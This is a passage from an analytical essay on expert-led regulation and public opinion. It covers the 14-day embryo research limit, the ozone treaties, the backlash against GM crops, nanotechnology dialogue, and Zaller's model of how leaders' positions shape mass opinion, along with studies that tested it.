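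In 1984, a majority of the Warnock committee recommended allowing embryo research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, which is a reason to draw the line there for someone who thinks moral status requires a single individual, though not for someone who thinks it begins at fertilisation. Warnock defended a fixed number of days because anyone can count them, which makes the rule easy to understand and enforce. An American government advisory board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979.

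Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos specially for it. The public argument was fiercer, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill, which would have stopped the research. The bill's opponents blocked it only by using up the time for debate.

Scientists, doctors and patients then founded a campaign group called Progress, which stressed infertility and inherited disease. Some scientists began to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" during its first 14 days, and critics accused them of trying to win a moral argument by changing a word. Two professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme that applied the 14-day limit. In April 1990, days after doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research.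 The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond the limit and created a public authority to license research.

The 14-day limit was still an elite proposal. An appointed committee chose it, and scientists were following it before Parliament voted. But the opponents of embryo research had a bill, a real chance of winning and eventually a public vote, which they lost. Nobody who opposed recombinant DNA research on moral grounds got as much from Asilomar. Giving opponents that chance left the future of embryo research uncertain for six years, during which Parliament might have stopped it altogether.

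Many other countries adopted the 14-day limit. By 2016 at least twelve had put it into law, and several more, including China and India, had it in national guidelines. Germany went further and banned all destructive research on embryos. The limit was popular partly because it barely restricted scientists, since no one in 1984 could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days. Its survival over the next three decades was therefore weak evidence that an early norm can last.

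The 14-day limit first constrained research in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of it. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, took growth beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited research. It said regulators might consider such work case by case, after special review and where the law and broad public support allowed it. The Health Council of the Netherlands in 2023 and Britain's embryo authority in 2024 recommended a new limit of 28 days. That limit would let researchers study the third and fourth weeks of development, which they know little about and when many miscarriages and birth defects begin. They can already study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies.

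In Britain, only Parliament can make that change. The professional society could revise its own guidelines, but it could not release British scientists from the 1990 Act. The Act's limit does not cover embryo-like models built from stem cells, and some of these scientists have turned to them. In 2024 a group of British scientists, lawyers and ethicists published a voluntary code for this work. The code sets no fixed number of days. Under it, researchers justify a limit for each project to an oversight committee.

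## Ozone, modified crops and nanotechnology: expert-led rules and public reaction, 1974–2009

The rules from Asilomar and the Warnock committee mainly restricted scientists, but to protect the ozone layer, governments had to restrict chemicals that companies sold worldwide and people used at home. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used to cool refrigerators, make foam and propel hairspray. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, and ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

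### Haas and the ozone treaties

The political scientist Peter Haas took the ozone treaties as a leading example of what an epistemic community can do. Adler had used the same idea to explain nuclear arms control. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined such a community as a network of experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. A chemist at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could have accepted in 1975 that chlorine destroys ozone, but he would not have belonged to the community if he saw no reason to limit CFCs.

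Haas argued that governments turn to specialists when they are uncertain where their interests lie. A minister who doesn't understand stratospheric chemistry can't tell whether her country would gain or lose from a ban on CFCs, so she asks specialists, and their account of cause and effect shapes what she thinks the country's interests are. Some specialists then take government posts, where their ideas can outlast the original crisis. Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states still limits how far governments follow such advice.

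His study of the treaties, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from the United Nations and the US State Department. He concluded that the community's members had gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Their most important success was influencing the US government and DuPont, because this changed the choice that other governments and firms faced.

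The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* records that 20 countries signed the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. That May, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Scientists had expected a gradual decline, and they disagreed over whether chlorine or a natural process had caused this "ozone hole". Governments nonetheless signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Michael McElroy, a Harvard physicist, told Congress only the following month that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the hole, according to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*.

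Governments therefore accepted costly limits based on a theory, as Haas would predict. But fear alone, prompted by the image of a hole in the sky, might have led them to do the same.

Haas also defined the community broadly. According to UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, his members included Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, a senior State Department official, as well as Rowland, Molina and McElroy. If the people who made American policy count as members, it is partly true by definition that the community influenced American policy. One could test the claim more strictly by counting only the scientists as members and checking whether officials changed their positions after hearing from them.

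Comparing countries does not settle the matter either. British and American scientists read the same journals, but Britain resisted strict limits until after Montreal. Haas could reply that the community had better access to officials in Washington, while someone who thinks business decides such rules could point to ICI, Britain's large CFC producer. Luck also played a part, because the European Community worked out its position in a committee of the past, present and future holders of its rotating presidency, and the committee's members could support tighter controls once Britain had left it.

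### Spray cans and DuPont's profits

American consumers reacted to the ozone theory a decade before the Montreal Protocol. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC spray cans immediately, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). The commission refused in July 1975 because it thought the evidence was insufficient. By then Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, had announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon had become the first state to ban them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

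World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but bad publicity cut it by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, according to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, a contemporary account. The whole fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by roughly 30%. According to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978), CFC releases from aerosols fell by about 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The federal ban began only in October 1978, but some manufacturers had probably switched early because they saw it coming, so the later part of the fall is weaker evidence of what consumers wanted.

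The public and regulators both moved faster than the leading expert committee advised. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but found that waiting two years for better data would change the eventual ozone loss by no more than a sixth of 1%. Within about a month, federal agencies began announcing plans to phase out most CFC sprays.

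The scientists had still raised the question, since no shopper could have noticed the ozone layer thinning. The boycott does not prove that people felt strongly, because roll-on deodorants cost little and worked about as well as sprays, and few people gave up their refrigerators. Public interest faded once most sprays no longer contained CFCs, and in the early 1980s new Academy reports lowered the forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%.

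In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke gives much of the credit for keeping ozone on the policy agenda to Radford Byerly, a congressional staff member. Byerly was largely responsible for wording in the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments that made regulatory action on ozone the default even when the science was uncertain. In the 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council used the law to sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to act. Byerly fits Kingdon's account of specialists who prepare solutions for politicians to use later.

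Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that money was a major reason DuPont changed sides on CFC limits. The collapse of the aerosol market left American producers with more factories than they needed, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. By the late 1970s DuPont had identified several substitutes, but it stopped funding the research because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available. An international limit on CFCs would create demand for the substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. It would also have fewer competitors, because the substitutes were hard to make.

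In 1986 two DuPont scientists tested how continued growth in CFC production would affect the ozone layer, and found significant losses in almost every scenario. That September the company publicly supported international limits. Its scientists' findings, the threat of a strict American law and the prospect of a better market all gave managers reason to support limits at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which one persuaded them.

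Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, finds that neither of the standard explanations, a chemical firm's search for profit and an expert consensus, adequately accounts for the protocol's success. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, stresses companies' control over technology, which limits what governments can realistically demand. Most plausibly, scientists made CFCs a public problem, consumers reduced what American producers had to lose, and substitutes turned DuPont, potentially the strongest opponent, into an ally. It is harder to say how often experts succeed without such an ally. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on epistemic communities has looked at groups of scientists in single cases.

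### How a norm spreads between states

The Montreal Protocol began with about two dozen signatories and had 198 parties by January 2024, according to UCLouvain. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage "life cycle" for norms that spread between states.

A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, people who promote a new standard of conduct, persuade some governments to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after seeing the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, which for ozone was the UN Environment Programme.

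A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters. A ban on land mines gains little from a country that neither makes nor uses them, but in 1997 the support of Britain and France, which made them, probably helped a great deal. In the second stage, the cascade, other governments follow quickly because they want legitimacy, want to conform, or want other leaders to think well of them. It took from 1848 to 1930 for 20 states to give women the vote, and then about 48 more did so in 20 years.

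In the last stage, internalisation, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit and training, and hardly anyone debates it. Few people now debate, for example, whether women should vote.

The public matters more in this account than its emphasis on entrepreneurs suggests. Before the tipping point, governments seldom adopt a norm without a strong domestic movement. Afterwards they often do so without domestic pressure, so a country can adopt a norm that its citizens have never debated.

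The one-third threshold is of limited use because every norm that spread to nearly all states must at some point have passed a third. To test it, a researcher would also need to count the norms that reached a third and stopped. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs. The Montreal Protocol fits their point about critical states better, since it could take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. But members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 they paid for poorer countries to switch. Many governments therefore had material reasons to join, whether or not they cared about their reputations.

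### Europe turns against modified crops

European governments agreed rules for genetically modified (GM) crops before shoppers could buy any. Officials, advised by scientists and lobbied by companies, did most of the work on the 1990 directive on releasing modified organisms, although Denmark and West Germany had already had public arguments about the technology. A company applied to one national authority, which assessed the risks to health and the environment. If the other countries did not object, the company could sell its product throughout the Community. The directive did not require authorities to consider whether anybody needed the crop or who would benefit, and it gave shoppers no general right to a label. In 1991 the European Commission's regular polling programme, Eurobarometer, ran its first survey devoted to biotechnology.

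In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of official reassurance about beef. A few weeks later the European Union approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its own weedkiller. The first large shipments arrived that autumn with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. Much processed food contained soya, so people could not easily avoid the modified beans. Greenpeace organised protests at the ports.

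The approval system made things worse. In June 1996, France was the only one of the 15 governments to support a modified maize from the Swiss firm Ciba-Geigy. The rules still let the Commission approve the maize unless the governments unanimously voted against it, and the Commission approved it in December.

British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From February 1996 two supermarket chains sold a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and initially sold well. The chains dropped it in 1999, when newspapers were attacking "Frankenstein foods" and supermarkets were competing to remove GM ingredients.

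George Gaskell and colleagues found in Eurobarometer surveys that optimism about biotechnology fell during the 1990s to a low in 1999, then recovered. Support for genetically modified (GM) food fell sharply in most countries between 1996 and 1999 and never fully returned, while support for medical uses, such as genetic testing, stayed high. Ignorance cannot explain why the same public accepted genetic medicine but rejected GM food, though many scientists blamed it for the opposition and only about a third of respondents knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes.

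Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues offered a better explanation in a 2001 report on 55 focus groups in five countries. Participants asked why anyone needed these crops, who would profit, who had decided, and what would happen if the experts were wrong, as they had been about beef. They did not demand zero risk. Dewey would have expected people to raise questions that the experts had left out. But the groups met after the campaigns had begun, so participants may have learned some of these questions from Greenpeace or the press. Campaigners, editors and supermarket executives are elites too, so the revolt was partly a contest between elites, and the public found one side more convincing.

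In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Approval by the governments needed 62 of 87 weighted votes, so 26 could block it, and these five countries had 30. When the governments were deadlocked, the Commission could legally have pressed ahead with approvals, as it had with the maize, but it stopped doing so. The Union approved no new GM crops or foods from October 1998 until May 2004, although no law imposed a moratorium and the experts' approval procedure remained legally in force.

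### GM Nation?

In 2002 the British government agreed to sponsor a national debate before deciding whether to allow commercial planting of genetically modified crops. An independent board ran the debate, called *GM Nation?*, on a budget of about £500,000. It began with nine workshops where the participants, mostly ordinary members of the public, chose the questions so that officials would not set the terms again. Then, for six weeks in June and July 2003, anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. There were about 675 meetings, and the organisers received nearly 37,000 questionnaires.

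Respondents were very hostile to GM crops and food. Some 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 93% thought profit rather than the public interest drove the technology, and only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

The obvious weakness was that participants selected themselves. The board had anticipated this and recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject to meet twice, two weeks apart, and look into it in between. They began less hostile and more undecided than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks, but also more willing to accept some benefits, such as those for medicine and poor countries. The board concluded that attitudes hardened as people engaged with the issue, but 77 people with no comparison group provided only weak evidence for this.

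Soon afterwards, a team of academic evaluators led by Tom Horlick-Jones compared the debate's results with a representative survey of 1,363 people. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Opponents did outnumber supporters, as the debate had indicated, but people's views were much less settled than it had suggested. The debate had measured the opinions of a group closer to what Almond called the attentive public. It might still have helped a minister guess how voters would react, since undecided people could easily have moved towards the more committed side.

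The debate's effect on policy is uncertain. In 2004 the government approved one modified maize with conditions. Bayer abandoned the crop within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

### Nanotechnology and early engagement

Many British officials and scientists concluded that they had asked the public about GM crops too late. They had a chance to ask earlier about nanotechnology, the design of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2003 the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. In a survey for the study, only 29% of about 1,000 people had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer any definition of it. The two academies recommended that the government pay for public dialogue before people formed firm opinions. They also wanted regulators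 to treat a chemical in the form of tiny particles as a new substance, because it can behave differently than it does in bulk.

This was close to Collingridge's advice to keep the argument open while the technology is still easy to change. But if most people have no view, the organisers must tell participants what the subject is and why it matters, so the organisers are again setting the agenda. In 2005, NanoJury UK brought together about twenty residents of Halifax, in northern England, and let them pick their first topic. They chose the exclusion of local young people, and discussed nanotechnology afterwards because the organisers wanted them to. They made sensible recommendations, including clearer labels and more openness about public spending, but officials did not have to follow them.

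Advocates of early dialogue generally hoped that balanced information would help people reach considered views, and perhaps bring them closer together. The law professor Dan Kahan and four colleagues tested a version of this hope in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They questioned about 1,850 Americans and placed them on two scales, one from respect for hierarchy to a preference for equality, and the other from individualism to concern for the community. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read only a short definition of it. The other half also read two paragraphs of equal length, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

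The team estimated that among people who read only the definition, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were equally likely to think the benefits would outweigh the risks, at about 61% of each group. Among people who read both paragraphs, the figure was 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians. The average answer barely changed, so the total alone would not have shown the split.

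Kahan's team argued that people notice and believe the facts that suit their values, so that someone who admires private enterprise takes in the benefits of a new industry while someone who distrusts it takes in the dangers. Because participants were randomly assigned, the paragraphs very likely caused the split. But each person read a few sentences alone at a computer and answered at once, and a jury that questions witnesses for several weeks might behave differently. The answers may also have been new non-attitudes. To check this by Converse's test, the researchers would have needed to ask the same people again months later.

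The division that appeared in the experiment did not become a public controversy. Manufacturers put nanoparticles in sunscreens, clothing and car parts, but no large movement formed against them, and nobody had an obvious reason to start one. Supporters of early dialogue can claim some credit, but no such movement formed in the United States either, where few people had taken part in any dialogue.

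### Why the outcomes differed

Experts were warning the public about ozone, and people only had to agree, whereas European regulators were offering reassurance about GM crops, shortly after similar reassurance about beef had proved wrong. Experts probably find it easier to persuade people to be cautious than to accept a risk, especially when someone else gets the benefit. American shoppers could act on the ozone warning by choosing a different deodorant. From 1977 they had the help of labels, which the CPSC said were meant to encourage people to cut back voluntarily. European shoppers in 1996, by contrast, could not tell which biscuits contained modified soya.

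These differences cannot be the whole explanation, because Americans were eating the same unlabelled soya and benefited no more from it, yet most did not object. Americans had not recently had a food scandal on the scale of Europe's. American opponents also had fewer ways to stop the crops, since federal agencies had decided to rely mainly on existing laws and no group of states could block an approval for the whole country. In Europe, opponents could halt the entire approval system by winning over a few national governments.

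Businesses were divided in both cases where the rules changed. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and European supermarkets could win customers by removing GM ingredients at little cost. With nanotechnology, no large company or retailer had much to gain from alarming the public.

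## How leaders' positions become mass opinion: Zaller's model and its tests, from 1992

The Americans in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment divided according to their values after reading a few sentences, although no politician had told them which side to take. Outside experiments, people often learn about a policy and who supports it at the same time. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal of where a trusted leader, party or expert stands, which people can use as a shortcut to an opinion. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller explained how these cues might spread through a population, and researchers have been testing his account ever since.

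### Receiving, accepting and sampling

Zaller named his model "receive-accept-sample", or RAS, after the steps between a leader's statement and a citizen's answer to a survey. *Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University course handout, reproduces the model's four axioms from his book.

The reception axiom is that the more closely people follow an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. The resistance axiom is that people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their values and loyalties, but "only to the extent that they possess the contextual information" to notice the conflict. For example, a conservative who hears that a bill will modernise patent law may approve of it, but he will probably be warier if he knows that a left-wing senator wrote it. The accessibility axiom is that ideas people have thought about recently come to mind fastest. The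 response axiom is that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, that come to mind at that moment.

The accessibility and response axioms put Zaller between Converse, who thought that many people had no real opinions, and Achen, who blamed vague questions. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about nuclear power, six favourable and four unfavourable, and answers with whichever one comes to mind first. The chance that she gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, hardly better than a coin toss. She has plenty of thoughts about nuclear power, but they are mixed. Zaller and Feldman therefore treated a survey answer as a sample of someone's thoughts rather than a report of a fixed preference. On this view, a leader can move the polls without changing anyone's mind, by reminding people of considerations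 they already hold.

The reception and resistance axioms give the model its core formula:

P(change) = P(receiving the message) × P(accepting it, once received)

Political awareness, or how much a person knows about politics, makes people more likely to receive a message but can make them less likely to accept it. The invented figures below show the results for a message that conflicts with people's values and one that does not.

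| Political awareness | Receives the message | Accepts it if it conflicts | Changes opinion | Accepts it if it does not conflict | Changes opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

When a message from leaders conflicts with people's values, those who pay a moderate amount of attention to politics change their opinions most. They follow politics closely enough to hear the message but don't know enough to see why they should object. The least attentive people change little because they are unlikely to hear the message, and the most attentive change about as little because they recognize the conflict. When the message doesn't conflict with people's values, the most attentive change most.

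### United leaders, divided leaders and Vietnam

The same table can represent two groups of voters. If a message conflicts with liberals' values but not with conservatives', the gap between the two groups is zero among the least aware, 10 percentage points among the middle group and 54 points among the most aware. Zaller called this widening gap under divided leaders the polarisation effect. If nobody sees a reason to resist, perhaps because leaders of every party agree, support for the policy rises with awareness in both groups. He called this the mainstream effect.

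One of Zaller's examples of united leadership was President Nixon's surprise decision in the summer of 1971 to control wages and prices. Commentators across the political spectrum praised it, although it reversed the administration's policy. A survey of political activists was under way at the time. As Zaller (1992) reports in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, support for controls among Republican activists rose almost overnight from 37% to 82%, while support among the whole public rose by about 10 points over the following weeks. Republican activists presumably could see that price controls conflicted with free-market principles, but they seem to have cared more about who was proposing the controls.

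Zaller's most detailed case was the Vietnam War. In 1964 most leaders of both parties supported American involvement, and people who knew more about politics supported it more, whether they were generally hawkish or dovish. By 1970 leaders had split, and people who knew more about politics supported the war more if they were hawks and less if they were doves.

Well-informed people could have produced this split by gradually thinking the war through for themselves. Zaller's best evidence against that explanation is that from 1964 to 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (1991) had developed a version of the model with two opposing messages to explain patterns like this. The case for the war was still prominent enough to reach moderately informed liberals, while the new case against it reached only those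 who followed politics closely. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if they had only been reasoning about the war at different speeds.

Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) used polls on American wars from the Second World War to Iraq to compare the influence of casualties and party leaders on public opinion. According to Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), the results also largely supported the view that leaders had more influence.

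At first, very few people receive messages about a new technology. If Zaller is right, people who follow public affairs closely will adopt the experts' view first, and they will agree with one another as long as the leaders they trust agree. If politicians later divide over the technology, a gap between their supporters should open first among these same attentive people. A poll that found an equally wide gap among people who knew almost nothing about politics would count against the model.

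### A failed test in Canada

In *The RAS Model* (2005), Agnieszka Dobrzynska and André Blais looked for that pattern in Canada's 1988 election, when parties fought over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The governing Conservatives supported it, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. Interviewers questioned about 80 voters a day throughout the 47-day campaign, 3,609 in all. Dobrzynska and Blais first measured who had received the parties' messages by whether people could say which parties wanted closer ties with the United States. Among the most politically aware third, 65% could, compared with 30% of the least aware third, as the reception axiom implies.

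The resistance axiom did much worse. Among people who had received the messages, party loyalty and attitudes to the United States strongly affected opinion on the agreement, but these influences were no stronger among the most aware. During the campaign, voters predisposed to oppose the agreement abandoned it in large numbers at every level of awareness. Support in this group fell by an estimated 66 percentage points among the least aware and 55 points among the most aware.

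Zaller had allowed for something like this. He expected awareness to matter less when a message is intense and familiar, because then even inattentive people hear it and learn who is on which side. Dobrzynska and Blais reply that free trade was intensely debated but also technical and unfamiliar, and that nobody has defined intensity or familiarity precisely. A researcher can therefore decide what kind of message it was after seeing the results. This is a serious weakness, but it affects the model less when a subject is new and little discussed, because messages about it are plainly neither intense nor familiar.

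Coppock (2016) challenged the resistance axiom more directly. In 20 survey experiments, people who read persuasive information moved slightly towards it whatever their ideology or earlier opinion, and in most cases the change lasted at least ten days. But everyone in such experiments is given the message, and unless the text identifies its political source, readers may lack the context that Zaller thought they needed to resist it. Coppock's results are strong evidence that people do not automatically reject unwelcome information, but weaker evidence about how they respond to an opponent's speech.

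### Following a politician

Voters often agree with the candidates they support, but this agreement doesn't show who influenced whom. Suppose two candidates, A and B, each have 100 supporters, and each group is evenly divided over a pension plan that A favours and B opposes. After a campaign about pensions, 75 of A's supporters favour the plan and 75 of B's oppose it. The result would be the same whether 25 people on each side changed candidates to match their view of the plan, or nobody changed candidates and 25 people on each side changed their view to match their candidate's.

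Gabriel Lenz distinguished these possibilities by using surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. In one case, similar to the invented one, George W. Bush proposed during the 2000 presidential campaign to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz found across several countries that voters rarely switched to the politician whose policy they preferred, even when the policy became very prominent. Often they chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's views. They did judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy.

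Lenz found that people who adopted their party's position during a campaign did not vote on the basis of it in that election. Zaller wrote that they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it," and he regarded this as a serious problem for his own book, which was about opinions that leaders had shaped. If following a leader is partly lip service, a poll in which 60% of voters echo their party's policy on a new technology is little help in predicting what would happen if the party changed that policy.

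Lenz studied events as they happened, so something else could have changed people's minds at the same time. To rule this out, David Broockman and Daniel Butler ran an experiment in which eight American state legislators sent constituents official letters whose contents the researchers varied at random. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, often a position the recipient had opposed in an earlier survey. A later, seemingly unrelated telephone survey asked people for their views. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) found that voters often adopted the legislator's position. Letters that argued for the position at length persuaded no more people than letters that barely explained it, as the Benton Institute's *How politicians change voters' minds* also notes. Voters also did not think less of a legislator for disagreeing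 with them.

Butler expected better-known politicians to have larger effects, according to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014). That may be wrong, because a president's opponents answer him within hours, while nobody wrote to these constituents to contradict their state legislator. The eight politicians also volunteered for the experiment, and they may have avoided any issue that could lose them votes. The experiment is most informative about subjects on which only one side is speaking, as is often the case with a new technology.

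In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders tested when cues work, using a national American survey on a range of international issues. Most earlier experiments had covered one issue at a time. The effect of cues depended on how divided Republicans and Democrats already were on an issue. When they were divided, people paid attention to which party a message came from, but on other issues the information in the message mattered more and could move supporters of both parties in the same direction. This fits the history of the ozone layer, which scientists brought to Americans' attention before the parties had fixed positions on it. The finding also suggests that experts are most persuasive early on and lose much of this advantage once a subject becomes partisan.

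### What friends add

A leader's message could also reach people indirectly, as Lazarsfeld's two-step flow implied. Lauren Santoro and five colleagues tested this in 2017 on real groups of friends at a large university in the American Midwest. They chose a subject on which few students had firm views: whether government or private companies should pay for space exploration. The 27 student organisations that produced usable data had 358 participants, 248 of whom had records complete enough for analysis.

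In Santoro, Assaf and colleagues' *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion*, each student named three friends in the group. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive four statements in favour of government investment or four in favour of private investment, mixed with six political facts. In each of ten rounds, students read one item, could look at their friends' latest answers, and then answered the same questions again. The researchers scored opinion from −1 (strongly pro-private) to +1 (strongly pro-government), and the average at the start was −0.04. By the fourth round, when a typical student had read only one or two of the slanted statements, the two groups had moved apart by more than chance would explain. Most individuals changed little or not at all.

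Students whose friends had read pro-government statements did not become detectably more pro-government. The researchers admit that the study might have missed a modest effect. Only 16 of the 248 students had three friends who all received pro-government messages, and only 40 had none who did. The design also left out most of what makes friends persuasive, because students saw their friends' answers on a tablet but the procedure gave them no chance to discuss the reasons, as the women of Decatur had done when they advised one another. The study therefore supports the claim that leaders can directly move opinion on an unfamiliar subject, but it leaves the two-step flow largely untested.

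Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff reached a different result about peers in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017). In five survey experiments, they told some participants what political leaders thought about a foreign policy question and others what ordinary people like themselves thought. Peers' views influenced participants at least as much as leaders' views did. Kertzer and Zeitzoff argue that people have principles even if they lack information about foreign affairs, and that they take guidance from those around them as well as from leaders.

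The two results are compatible. Santoro's students usually had friends who had read opposing messages, so the friends' influence partly cancelled out, while Kertzer and Zeitzoff's participants received one clear report of what their peers believed. Peer influence is probably strongest when all of a person's peers agree.

### When people know what a policy would do

In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported that students would support either a generous or a harsh welfare plan if he told them their party supported it. John Bullock suspected that experiments like this gave people too little to think about besides the party label. His *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) describes two experiments in which people read news-style accounts of changes to a state's health care programme for the poor. He varied both what the changes would do and which party's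 legislators supported them. When the description was reasonably full, people responded to the policy's content at least as much as to the party cues, and the cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy.

This seems to contradict Broockman and Butler's finding that longer letters did not help. But their longer letters contained a politician's arguments for a position, which readers have more reason to discount than the details Bullock gave of what a policy would do. Bullock also stressed that people rarely know this much about a policy outside an experiment, so the two studies may describe the same citizens under different conditions. For a new technology, much then depends on whether anyone tells people concretely what a proposed rule would allow.

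The political scientist Christopher Wlezien presented another kind of evidence that citizens respond to policy in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. Wlezien argued that the public treats government spending in a similar way. The signal it sends, R, is the difference between the level of policy it wants, P*, and the level it has, P:

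R = P* − P

Suppose the average voter wants defence spending of 60 on some scale, and the government spends 50. The signal is +10, and polls show a demand for more spending. If the government then raises spending to 65, the signal becomes −5 and polls show a demand for cuts, although the average voter still wants 60. Wlezien found this pattern for defence and for a group of social programmes, using American survey answers from 1973 onwards on whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount.

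Thermostatic opinion is hard to reconcile with the view that the public simply follows its leaders. When a popular president increases spending, a public that took its views from him should ask for even more, yet demand usually falls. But the formula does not explain what determines P*, the public's preferred level of policy, and leaders might influence that. People also cannot react to policies they don't know exist. If they have never heard of a technology, they won't notice that the rules for it have become too strict or too lax, so public opinion cannot correct early rules until something makes them visible.

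### Where leaders get their positions

A leader who appears to be shaping opinion may be adjusting to what he expects voters to think later. The political scientist V. O. Key called views that do not show up in current polls but would matter at a future election "latent opinion." Zaller applied the idea to Vietnam. In 1963 President Kennedy privately told a journalist that the United States had no hope of staying there, but that he could not "give up a piece of territory like that to the Communists" and then expect voters to re-elect him. Polls at the time showed no strong public commitment to Vietnam. If Kennedy read the voters correctly, leaders' unity in 1964 was partly a response to public opinion, and the mainstream effect overstates their influence.

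Some opinions also resist cues from leaders. Zaller describes research by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels on abortion, based on interviews with the same Americans in 1982 and 1997. Of 935 people, only nine had no opinion on abortion in 1982 and twelve in 1997. The correlation between their views in the two years was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 for party loyalty. During those years the parties took opposite sides, and the correlation between abortion views and party rose from 0.07 to 0.22. Some people had adopted their party's view, but others, especially women, had switched to the party that shared theirs. Leaders are therefore less able to shape opinion on a technology that touches such a conviction, as embryo research did, than on one that raises only technical questions.

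Zaller also changed his mind about the role of experts. His book had ended with the parable of Purple Land, an imaginary country where specialists of every political outlook study each problem honestly. Politicians and journalists pass on their conclusions, and citizens follow the specialists who share their values. Elite leadership would then be fairly harmless, because people would hold roughly the opinions they would have reached with full information. Twenty years later Zaller abandoned the parable. He now thought that new party positions in the United States came less from science-minded experts than from interest groups and activists, who fought their way into the parties and made politicians adopt their causes. Party supporters then adopted the same positions.

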